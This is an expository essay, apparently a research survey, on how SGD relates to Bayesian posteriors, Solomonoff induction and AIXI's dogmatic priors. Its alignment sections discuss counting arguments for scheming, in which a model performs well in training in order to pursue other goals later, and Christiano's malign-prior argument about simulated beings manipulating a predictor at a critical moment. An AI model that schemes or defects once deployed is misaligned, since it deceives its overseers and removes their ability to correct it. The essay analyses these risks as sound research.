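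Below about 400 examples the sorting became unreliable, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the match there. The larger limitation is how much is known about this network, which has 18 parameters, an explicit formula for its loss, and solutions that researchers can list and draw. In a large language model, researchers don't know the competing solutions or their constants, and they are far from being able to run random walks that explore the whole posterior.

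### What one can say without a limit

There is a finite-sample bound that uses the same notion of volume. For independent examples, the Bayesian learner's expected excess loss, averaged over its first $n$ predictions, is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{v(\varepsilon)}$$

for any $\varepsilon$, where $v(\varepsilon)$ is again the prior probability of settings within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The proof takes a few lines and needs neither analyticity nor realizability. If $n$ is a billion and the settings within 0.01 of the truth have prior probability $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, the bound is 0.011. So a Bayesian network can generalize well at a stated $n$ even if the good settings are a fantastically small part of the parameter space. In this bound the learning coefficient drops out, and the quantity to find is the volume at the scale of interest.

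An estimate of $\lambda$ at one scale tells us how fast the volume is shrinking there, not how much is left. In principle researchers can get the whole free energy by repeating the sampling at every $\beta$ from 0 to 1, because

$$F_n = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(w)]\,d\beta$$

holds exactly at any $n$. The lower-order terms are all included. The difficulty is practical, since the samples have to represent the whole parameter space at each $\beta$, and a sampler that stays near one trained network covers only its own neighborhood.

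## Whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian sampling

The theorems in the last section describe a Bayesian posterior, but developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches of examples. They apply to a trained network only if SGD picks parameters with roughly the probabilities that the posterior assigns them.

To state this premise exactly, let $Q(f)$ be the probability that a training run, with its random starting values and random batches, ends with a network that computes the function $f$. The strong form of the premise is that training and the posterior give the same distribution over functions:

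$$Q(f) \approx P(f \mid D) \quad\text{for every } f.$$

The usefulness of this approximation depends on what "≈" means. If the two distributions differ by at most 0.02 on any set of functions, 2% of training runs could still produce a dangerous function, even if such functions have a total posterior probability of one in a billion. Ruling this out requires a bound on the ratio of the two probabilities. If $Q(f)$ is never more than $C$ times $P(f \mid D)$, training produces a dangerous function with probability at most $C$ in a billion. The constant $C_{\text{bad}}$ in the safety theorem by Bengio and colleagues plays a similar role.

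The weak form is only about ranking. If the posterior gives region A of parameter space more probability than region B, training ends in A more often than in B. The weak form holds even if the posterior favors A by a million to one and training favors it by only 51 to 49. In the earlier example of a shortcut that competes with the intended behavior, we could use the weak form to predict whether training favors the shortcut at a given sample size, but not how often a run ends with it.

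### Why noisy training might sample a posterior

The noisy gradient descent that researchers use to estimate learning coefficients can also sample the posterior itself. Its standard form, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), uses the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla\big[nL_n(w_t) - \log\varphi(w_t)\big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise and the gradient comes from a random batch. With small steps and enough time, the settings it visits follow the posterior closely. SGD has no such noise term, and *MCMC* (2025), an overview of sampling methods, describes its aim as a single low-loss setting rather than a sample. But random batches make its steps noisy anyway. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would follow the same kind of equation if this noise were equally strong everywhere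 and in every direction, and it would sample the posterior if the noise also had the right overall strength.

The noise isn't equally strong in every direction, and this can change the distribution that SGD settles into. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\frac12 hw^2$, with curvature $h$. The posterior variance of $w$ is about $1/(nh)$. For a well-fitted model with log loss, the gradient from a batch of $B$ examples has variance of about $h/B$, and under SGD with a constant learning rate $\eta$, the variance of $w$ settles at about $\eta/(2B)$, which doesn't depend on $h$.

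With a million training examples, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.0002, SGD has a variance of $10^{-6}$ in a direction with curvature 1, which matches the posterior. In a flatter direction with curvature 0.01, the posterior variance is $10^{-4}$ but SGD's is still $10^{-6}$, so no single learning rate matches the posterior in both directions. The starting point stops mattering after about 5,000 steps in the first direction, or half a pass through the data, but only after about 500,000 steps, or 50 passes, in the flatter one.

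### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the strong form directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Their co-author Skalse later criticized singular learning theory.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, using 10,000 images. They identified the network's function by its answers on 100 test images, which leaves $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions that fit the training set. They trained a million networks from random starting values, stopping each one the first time it made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

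The million posterior samples came from a Gaussian process, which describes a random network in the limit of infinite width. The comparison itself therefore relies on a limit result, although earlier work had found the approximation accurate for wide finite networks.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling, and the two probabilities for each function typically agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other architectures, with several variants of SGD, and on images of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere.

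The match was weaker for rare functions. Both methods found 913 of the same functions, which made up 99.96% of the Bayesian probability but 97.70% of SGD's. When Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, the functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's. The test error was 5.8% for the Bayesian samples and 13.4% for the trained networks. Training results also depended on batch size, which the Bayesian posterior does not involve. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

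Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by the enormous range of the probabilities. If a function occupies far more of parameter space than the others, training will probably reach it from more starting points, even if training has biases of its own. This argument doesn't require SGD to reach equilibrium, so it can apply to networks whose training stops at the first zero-error pass. It also predicts the failure with random labels, which spread the posterior more evenly across functions.

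The experiment is limited as evidence about alignment, and more samples wouldn't fix this. Two networks count as the same function if they agree on 100 ordinary digits, however differently they would behave on other inputs. The strong form may therefore hold for answers on familiar data but not for behavior on unfamiliar data.

### Where SGD gets stuck

Small examples show how SGD can depart from the posterior. In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer ran it on losses with one or two parameters, where one can plot the whole posterior. In the first experiment the loss was

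$$(w+1.8)^2(w-1.8)^4,$$

which has a sharp minimum at $-1.8$ and a flatter one at $1.8$. Of 10,000 runs with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, nearly all had moved to the flatter minimum within 500 steps. The posterior also ends up there, though the two distributions had different shapes at any finite time. With exponents of 4 and 6 instead of 2 and 4, both minima were flat, and no run that started near the less flat one ever left it. The posterior moves to the flatter minimum as data accumulate.

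With two parameters the obstacle need not be a barrier. Corlouer compared the losses

$$(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^4.$$

Both losses are zero everywhere on the line $w_1=0$ and flattest at the origin. On the first loss, random batches keep pushing SGD off the line, where the slope pushes it toward the origin. SGD therefore zigzags inward, slowing as it gets closer. On the second loss, both the average gradient and the gradient noise vanish on the line. SGD came to rest beside the line and stayed at the same distance from the origin, while the posterior concentrated at the origin as the number of examples grew.

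But the posterior concentrates very slowly in this last case. The line and the origin have the same learning coefficient, $1/4$, and the posterior favors the origin only because of its higher multiplicity. With a uniform prior on the square from $-1$ to $1$, the strip with $|w_2|<0.1$ starts with 10% of the probability. By direct calculation, it has about 15% after 5,000 examples and reaches 50% only at around $10^{13}$ examples. So SGD would miss the posterior's limit here, but at practical sample sizes the posterior is also far from it.

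These results partly answer a doubt raised in *My impression of singular learning theory*, a skeptical comment whose author could see why SGD would be attracted to broad basins but saw no mechanism drawing it to singular points. Noise in the steep directions is one such mechanism, but it stops working where no steep directions remain. The toy network with pentagon and hexagon solutions also provides evidence for the weak form, since Chen and colleagues found that the same polygons that dominate its posterior also shape the course of SGD training. The posterior is therefore a useful guide to which solutions exist, but SGD may pass through a solution without stopping there.

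### A tempered posterior, under conditions

The most developed theoretical link is due to Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous medium, like water seeping through soil. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. The weights of a network late in training usually drift more slowly, as if most paths were blocked, and the distance grows as $t^{1/d_{\text{walk}}}$ with $d_{\text{walk}}$ above 2. Hennick and De Baerdemacker relate this exponent to the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ by

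$$d_{\text{walk}} = \frac{2\lambda}{d_s},$$

where the spectral dimension $d_s$ measures how fast SGD spreads into new settings. They then approximate the strength of the diffusion at a length scale $\xi$ by $D_\xi = \xi^{\,2-d_{\text{walk}}}$. If the process settles down, its distribution is

$$p_s(w) \propto e^{-L_n(w)/D_\xi}$$

in suitable units. The posterior is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$, so one can recover it by raising $p_s$ to the power $nD_\xi$ and multiplying by the prior. This makes SGD's distribution a tempered posterior, one whose likelihood is raised to a power, with the power depending on how easily SGD can move around.

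The result is local because it assumes that $D_\xi$, and therefore $\lambda$, is about constant over the region. The derivation doesn't give the odds that a run ends in one region rather than another with a different learning coefficient, which is the comparison that matters most in the alignment examples.

The formula is also sensitive to $\xi$, which the theory does not specify. For one image network, Hennick and De Baerdemacker report a $\lambda$ of about 72 and a $d_s$ of 0.57, so $d_{\text{walk}}$ is about 253. The formula then gives a $D_\xi$ of 1 at $\xi=1$ and about $10^{75}$ at $\xi=0.5$. They describe the formula as a scaling law rather than an exact relation.

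To test the link with the posterior, they trained 500 small networks to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, using 512 examples and 200 passes through the data. They sampled the posterior with SGLD and grouped the solutions into clusters. Uncorrected SGD favored one cluster more than the posterior did. After the correction with $\xi=0.5$, the two distributions nearly matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

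The raw mismatch counts against the strong form, and the corrected match is weaker support than it appears in the figure because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose $\xi$ by comparing the predicted distribution of SGD solutions with the observed one. They also started SGLD from solutions that SGD had already found, so regions that SGD never reaches would probably be missing from both sides of the comparison. The diffusion picture has broader support, since it fits the slow drift of weights in small language models, with up to 33 million parameters, that they trained for another thousand steps.

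### How far language-model training is from these conditions

The 2026 theorem covers plain SGD with large batches and a small learning rate, after a long run and near a local steady state, if one exists. Large language model training usually differs from this in several ways.

Developers typically use Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This changes both the noise and the directions in which the parameters move easily. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their theory is incomplete for such optimizers, which can have several spectral dimensions during one run.

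Developers also shrink the learning rate as training proceeds. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) derives its stationary distribution for SGD with a constant learning rate, which keeps SGD bouncing around the optimum. The paper contrasts this with the traditional decreasing rate, which makes SGD converge to a point. In the quadratic example, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 eventually cuts SGD's variance by the same factor but doesn't change the posterior's variance.

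Most pretraining runs go through most of their data about once. In the same example, one pass was enough time for the direction with curvature 1 to settle, but only a fiftieth of the time the flatter direction needed, so the flatter parameter would end close to where it started. Corlouer notes that developers don't typically train large language models to convergence, so there may be no steady state to describe.

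None of this proves that language-model training departs far from the posterior. The argument that outcomes with more volume attract more starting points doesn't require training to reach a steady state, and it could hold despite all of these differences. It is most reliable when one outcome has vastly more volume than another, and unreliable when the posterior odds are close.

### Counting arguments about goals

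Some arguments about the goals of future AI systems depend on this premise. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives their general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The best-known example is about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In the version by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to perform well in training. High-reward schemers therefore outnumber high-reward non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

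Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. It says SGD should select a network that overfits, because networks that generalize must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do anything on new inputs and so are more numerous. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function picked at random from those that fit the 992 would get about 0.005% of the other problems right, yet trained networks generalize, even though bad solutions are within reach. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data, and these often lie close to the good solutions that SGD finds.

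The reply refutes any argument that gives each function or each goal equal weight. In the digit experiment, equal weights would have given the few tens of leading functions less than $10^{-28}$ of the probability, but they got 90%. A defender of the argument can instead count parameter settings, weighted by the prior. The overfitting parallel doesn't refute this version, because in the experiments by Mingard and colleagues the functions that generalize also had the most volume in parameter space.

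The weighted version requires numbers that nobody has. Suppose there are a million scheming goals for every acceptable one, but each acceptable goal occupies a billion times as much of the low-loss parameter space as each scheming goal. The posterior then favors acceptable goals by a thousand to one. With the same count of goals, it would favor scheming if the ratio of volumes were less than a million. A training process that multiplies the odds of scheming by more than a thousand would also reverse the result.

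Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument, that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that the same could once have been said of overfitting. The parallel is imperfect because developers can measure overfitting on held-out examples and have long kept the methods that avoid it. A schemer would also do well on those examples, so developers can't use them to select against it.

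## Universal priors and the size of their constants

The counting arguments about scheming need a prior weight for every outcome that training could produce. In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every source of data a computer could simulate and gives more weight to sources with shorter programs. His predictor has an error bound that holds at every finite time. The bound contains a constant, the length of a program in bits. The bound's practical value depends on how large that constant is and on whether any learner that people can run satisfies the same bound.

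### Deriving the error bound

Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with the string $x$ of zeros and ones:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $p$ runs over the programs that make the computer print $x$, with no unused bits at the end, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by comparing $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$. Some programs stop after printing $x$, so these two values add up to less than $M(x)$, and the predictor rescales them.

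Suppose the data come from a source $\mu$, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. With probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$ the coin flips begin with that program, and the computer then uses the remaining flips to print a random sample from $\mu$. Therefore

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad\text{for every } x,$$

up to a constant factor that depends only on the computer. This is the dominance property.

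The computer scientist Marcus Hutter needs nothing else to derive the error bound. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, first takes logarithms, which gives $\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)} \le K(\mu)\ln 2$. The log probability of a string is the sum of the log probabilities of its bits. Averaged over strings from $\mu$, the left side is therefore the total KL divergence between the true next-bit probabilities and the predicted ones. For any two probabilities $y$ and $z$ of a one, that divergence is at least $2(y-z)^2$. Write $\mu_t$ and $M_t$ for the true and predicted probabilities that bit $t$ is a one. Then for every $n$,

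$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

### What 10,000 bits of complexity allow

If the shortest program for the source is 10,000 bits long, about 1,250 characters of text, the total expected squared error is at most 3,466, however long the sequence is. Over a trillion bits, the average expected squared error per bit is at most 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. This is an excellent guarantee if only average accuracy matters.

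A fully wrong prediction, which gives probability 0 to a bit that is certain to come, has a squared error of 1, so the bound allows about 3,466 of them. This is only an upper limit, because dominance prevents $M$ from giving probability 0 to anything that can happen. For a source with no randomness, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) bounds the total log loss by $K(\mu)$ bits. A prediction that gives the correct bit a probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits to this loss, so at most 1,505 predictions can be that bad.

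The bound doesn't determine when the errors happen. Suppose a source prints a trillion zeros, then a one, then zeros forever. Its program is short, because a trillion is easy to describe, but a Solomonoff predictor will give another zero a probability close to 1 when the one arrives. A program of nearly the same length could delay the one until after $10^{100}$ zeros. Chernov and colleagues note that $M$ is too general to allow useful statements about its accuracy at a particular time. But for independent draws from a simple source, the error typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

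They also prove a tighter bound for a predictor that has already seen some data. After $l$ symbols $x$, the total future error is at most

$$\big(K(\mu \mid x) + K(l)\big)\ln 2$$

plus a constant, where $K(\mu\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$ when it can read $x$. Their example is a source that repeats one picture of 512 by 512 pixels forever. If the picture is random, $K(\mu)$ is about 6.3 million bits, and the original bound allows millions of errors. Once the predictor has seen the picture, the new bound allows only a constant number. The term $K(l)$ is small too, at most about 50 bits plus a constant when $l$ is a trillion. But $K(\mu\mid x)$ still includes whatever the source does that the data haven't revealed. A trillion zeros don't help to describe a source that is about to print a one.

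Defenders can point out that no other predictor does much better. Suppose a source repeats a block of 10,000 random bits forever. During the first block, no predictor can beat a guess of one half. That guess has a squared error of 0.25 per bit, or 2,500 in total, which is most of the 3,466 that the bound allows. Hutter (2007) notes more generally in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that errors proportional to $K(\mu)$ are unavoidable for most sources.

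### The choice of computer

The value of $K(\mu)$ depends on which universal computer, or programming language, defines it. By the invariance theorem, switching from one computer to another changes $K$ by at most a constant, because the second can run the first one's programs with an interpreter. If the interpreter is one megabyte, the constant is 8 million bits, so a source with a complexity of 10,000 bits on one computer could have a complexity of 8,010,000 bits on another. This can add about 2.8 million to the error bound.

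Hutter writes this constant as $O(1)$ and assumes it has a reasonable size for natural computers. He considers a length of 100 or "maybe even" $2^{30}$ reasonable, but not $2^{500}$. A constant of $2^{30}$ bits would add 372 million to the error bound.

These numbers matter little for average accuracy over a large dataset. Over $10^{13}$ bits, a little more than a terabyte, a total of 372 million averages 0.000037 per bit. The complexity of the source is a more serious unknown. A predictor that always gives a probability of one half has a squared error of at most 0.25 per bit, so Solomonoff's bound improves on this only when $K(\mu)$ is below about $0.72n$. For $10^{13}$ bits of human writing, $K(\mu)$ would have to be below about 7.2 trillion bits, and nobody knows whether the process that produces human writing is that simple.

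The invariance theorem applies to two fixed computers as the sequence grows. Sterkenburg (2026) emphasizes in *Solomonoff Induction* that if we instead fix the sequence and then choose the computers, the two complexities can differ by any amount. On some sequences, the predictions of two universal predictors never even converge to each other. Sterkenburg also questions whether the preference for short programs explains the predictor's success, because convergence follows from dominance, and any prior that gives every computable source a positive weight is dominant in this sense. This is right about the limit. At a finite time, the weights matter a great deal because they set the constant, but the theory doesn't determine which computer should define them.

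### A universal prior that makes AIXI do nothing

A predictor with a bad prior eventually corrects it because the data arrive whatever it predicts, but an agent's actions affect what it sees. AIXI, Hutter's extension of Solomonoff induction to agents, uses a universal mixture $\xi$ over environments that a computer could simulate. At every step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward under $\xi$. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less so that the total is finite. The total is also scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

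For prediction, the choice of computer costs a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such protection. They start from any policy $\pi$ that a computer can carry out, for example never doing anything. They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior is

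$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This prior is still universal because every environment keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so its observations can't change their relative weights. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent remains 99% sure that it is in $\nu$. If it deviates, it expects a reward of at most 0.0099, since it can get a reward only if it is not in $\nu$, which it considers 1% likely. So it does nothing as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

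Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It does a predictor almost no harm. By their count, the computer that defines this prior can run the ordinary computer's programs with a 7-bit interpreter, which would add about 2.4 to Solomonoff's error bound. But the same prior, with the same 7-bit interpreter, can make an agent ignore everything except one policy. Requiring each computer to have a short interpreter for the other would not exclude such a prior, because a policy like doing nothing has a short program.

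One of their examples is an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. The problem disappears if the agent cares only about its next reward, because the threat of zero reward later then has no effect. The results also don't cover every class of environments. A Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally in a class where it can always recover from its mistakes, provided its planning horizon grows without limit.

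Leike and Hutter construct another bad prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. The computer that defines this prior reads $m$ random bits before each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over those bits, the agent's observations don't depend on its actions, so every policy is equally good. They call this computer unnatural because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer. The same trick weakens the guarantee for prediction, because if every program is longer than $m$ bits, the bound allows all $m$ predictions to be wrong.

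Pareto optimality was supposed to be a property of AIXI that doesn't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is, including one that does nothing. Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history $h$. Consider an environment that produces $h$ and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment, $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

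Another optimality claim is that AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Hutter proposed with Shane Legg. The measure averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior, so scores depend on the choice of computer that defines the prior. With one choice, AIXI scores close to the minimum, and with another, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Because AIXI also fails to learn optimal behavior in some computable environments, even in the limit, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

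No one would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and the result leaves open whether AIXI would behave well with an ordinary programming language. But it shows that universality alone doesn't guarantee good behavior, so anyone who offers AIXI's optimality as an assurance also has to defend a choice of computer. One attempt to find a natural choice tried to average over computers according to how easily they simulate one another, but the average it needed doesn't exist.

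### No computable predictor is universal

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because no program computes $M$. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor converges to the right answer on every computable sequence, so a cleverer definition wouldn't fix the problem. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Suppose such a predictor existed. We could then build a sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never converges on it and its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

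Solomonoff's approach, in the version Leonid Levin made rigorous, is meant to get around this by including programs that may stop printing. $M$ then belongs to the class of sources it covers, and a program can compute increasing lower bounds that converge to $M(x)$. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and Sterkenburg proves that no program can do the same for the ratio. A program can produce guesses that converge to the right probability, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one.

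A user therefore has to decide when to stop and use the current guess. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. No method that people can run can be universal, and each will do well on some sources and badly on others.

Putnam's proof matters less for a particular dataset than for the claim of universality. Its sequence is built with access to the predictor. Ordinary text doesn't arise that way, so the proof doesn't limit how well a computable predictor can do on it. This kind of failure is more realistic if an adversary can query a model and pick the inputs on which it does worst.

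One can also keep the error bound by giving up universality. A mixture over all programs of at most $L$ bits that need at most $s$ steps per prediction is computable, and the derivation still works for any source in that class. But computing the mixture requires trying every program in the class. A machine that tried a billion billion programs a second would get through about $3\times10^{25}$ in a year, roughly the number of 84-bit programs. A source with a 10,000-bit program would be far out of reach.

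### The malign-prior argument

Solomonoff's bound limits the number of bad predictions but not when they occur. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that something could exploit this. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a post that questions his argument, traces it to a blog post he wrote in 2016. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) expands on the argument. Its five steps depend on unlimited computing power to different degrees.

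1. People use the universal prior for a prediction that guides an important action. In the setting of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, they ask it to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Taken literally, this step needs more than any computer can do.
2. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. This step depends on free computation, because the prior takes account of a program's length but not its running time. A program that takes $10^{100}$ steps to print its first bit loses no weight for it.
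3. Some of these beings work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior, and which of their predictions matter. The beings need a great deal of computing power of their own to do this, and they have it only if the simulation is free to run that long.
4. They arrange for their universe to print the same data that the people have seen, and then a different continuation at the important moment. Matching the data and then deviating doesn't in itself need unlimited computation. The program for a trillion zeros followed by a one does the same thing.
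5. Together, the programs that contain such beings outweigh the honest program for the data. This is a comparison of program lengths. Free computation is relevant only because without it most of the competing programs would not be available.

The last step is the hardest to assess. If the honest program has 10,000 bits and the manipulators have the combined weight of a 9,980-bit program, the odds favor the manipulated continuation by about a million to one. The odds reverse if the manipulators' combined weight is that of a 10,020-bit program. Switching to a computer that differs by a one-megabyte interpreter can shift such a comparison by up to 8 million bits, so the conclusion may hold for one universal prior and fail for another.

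The argument is consistent with Solomonoff's bound. In the first case, the correct bit has a probability of about one in a million, which is a log loss of 20 bits. A total of 10,000 bits allows 500 such predictions. Each wrong prediction eliminates the programs that made it, so the honest program prevails in the limit, but one mistake may cause lasting harm if the action is irreversible.

Cole Wyeth, who works on theories of universal AI, used to reject Christiano's malign prior argument. As he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he thought the universal distribution reasoned correctly, so its beliefs should track reality. He held that if it gives serious weight to the possibility that it may be in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then we should too, and acting on that belief isn't falling for an attack. This is a good defense of idealized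 models in general, because it treats an ideal reasoner's uncomfortable conclusion as evidence about the world rather than a fault in the reasoner. Wyeth has since changed his mind somewhat.

His original point holds for someone who accepts the universal prior as a statement of what to believe. But people who build a predictor may have good reason to think their data come from an ordinary sensor. If they are right, the manipulated prediction is wrong, whatever reasoning led to it. The defense is weaker still because two ideal reasoners who define the prior with different computers can disagree about how likely the interference is.

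One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that this is more a problem of decision theory than of belief. On this view, the manipulators interfere only because it works, so a user who firmly commits to not acting on such predictions would give them no reason to try. Another comment is about where the user's model of this decision problem comes from. If it comes from the universal prior, the decision already depends on the beliefs in question.

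The role of computing power is clearest in the comments on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. One objection is that the argument works only if understanding the prior well enough to control its output takes less computing power than running it. Beings inside a program can't run the full prior, since no program can, so they would have to predict its behavior some other way. The reply is that such differences are common, because the same problem usually has algorithms of very different efficiency, and a manipulating program only needs a more efficient one than the predictor that contains it uses.

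The reply makes the gap plausible but doesn't show that beings in a small simulated world could cross it. How a realistic learner penalizes running time also matters. If a program loses one bit of weight each time its running time doubles, a simulation of $10^{100}$ steps loses only 332 bits, which might not change the outcome. A hard limit on running time rules out that simulation. Neural networks have such a limit because they do a bounded amount of arithmetic for each prediction, far too little to simulate a universe with evolved life, so the literal argument doesn't apply to them. A network could still fit all of its training data and then behave differently at an important moment, which is the worry about scheming again. We can't use the universal prior to estimate how likely gradient descent is to find such a network.

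### Whether neural networks inherit the bound

Several researchers have proposed that modern networks approximate Solomonoff induction. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that transformers do this better than any other existing sequence prediction method. They discuss evidence for and against this hypothesis and offer alternatives.

Other evidence comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a 2025 paper by Mingard and three co-authors that Sterkenburg discusses. The paper examines how often networks with random parameters compute each function from lists of zeros and ones to a single zero or one. The probability of a function was roughly $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ measures the function's complexity using Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard way of shrinking computer files. Mingard and his co-authors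 see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's prior, since every function is possible but simple ones are exponentially more likely.

Sterkenburg finds this bias interesting but doubts that the link to Solomonoff adds anything. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal computer and finite limits. Saying that transformers approximate it is therefore close to empty unless one also specifies the computer and the size of the error. Every computable approximation also lacks the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) agrees that Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't automatically extend to transformers and that the two systems are not equivalent in general.

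The derivation of the error bound shows what a network would need. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a network gives to a string $x$. If, for some number $c$,

$$q(x) \ge 2^{-c}\,\mu(x) \quad\text{for every } x,$$

then its total expected squared error is at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}c$, by the same three steps. Being close to $M$ on typical text doesn't establish this inequality. Suppose a network agrees with $M$ everywhere except that, after one rare phrase, it gives the correct next bit a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Tests on ordinary text would find no difference unless the phrase came up, but $c$ would be about a million higher, and the network might fail on the one input that mattered.

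On any sequence, whether or not it comes from a computable source, the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of the computable predictor's program. A training procedure that predicts each part of its data before learning from it is a computable predictor, and its program consists of the training code and the random seed, not the finished parameters. If these fit into ten megabytes, Solomonoff's predictor would lose at most 80 million bits more than the training procedure, which is at most 0.000008 bits of loss per bit over $10^{13}$ bits of data. The inequality doesn't limit how much more the training procedure can lose than Solomonoff's predictor.

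That inequality fits Solomonoff's description of his theory, which Hutter quotes, as "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems". No practical method can beat the ideal by more than the length of the method's program, so the ideal shows how much room there is for improvement. But the inequality gives an upper limit on the ideal's loss, and developers who want assurance need an upper limit on the network's loss.

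The measurements of random networks may be more useful without the universal prior. A Bayesian learner whose prior gives the true function a probability of $2^{-30}$ has a total log loss of at most 30 bits, so it gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less at most 30 times. A Boolean function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, and a uniform prior over all $2^{128}$ such functions would allow mistakes on all 128. The bias toward simple functions therefore matters at a finite sample size, and one can estimate its strength by sampling. Applying the bound to a trained network still requires that gradient descent behave like Bayesian sampling and that the network's prior favor the true function.

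## Agents that are guaranteed to behave well eventually

With the wrong universal prior, AIXI can do nothing forever and still be optimal according to that prior. Theorists therefore wanted a standard of success that doesn't depend on the prior. The usual one is asymptotic optimality, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). It requires an agent to eventually act as well as possible in every environment in some class, however long that takes. To meet this standard, an agent has to explore, which is fatal in some environments.

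### What asymptotic optimality requires

Let $h_{<t}$ be everything an agent has done and seen before step $t$. The value $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from then on in environment $\mu$, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could get from the same point. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

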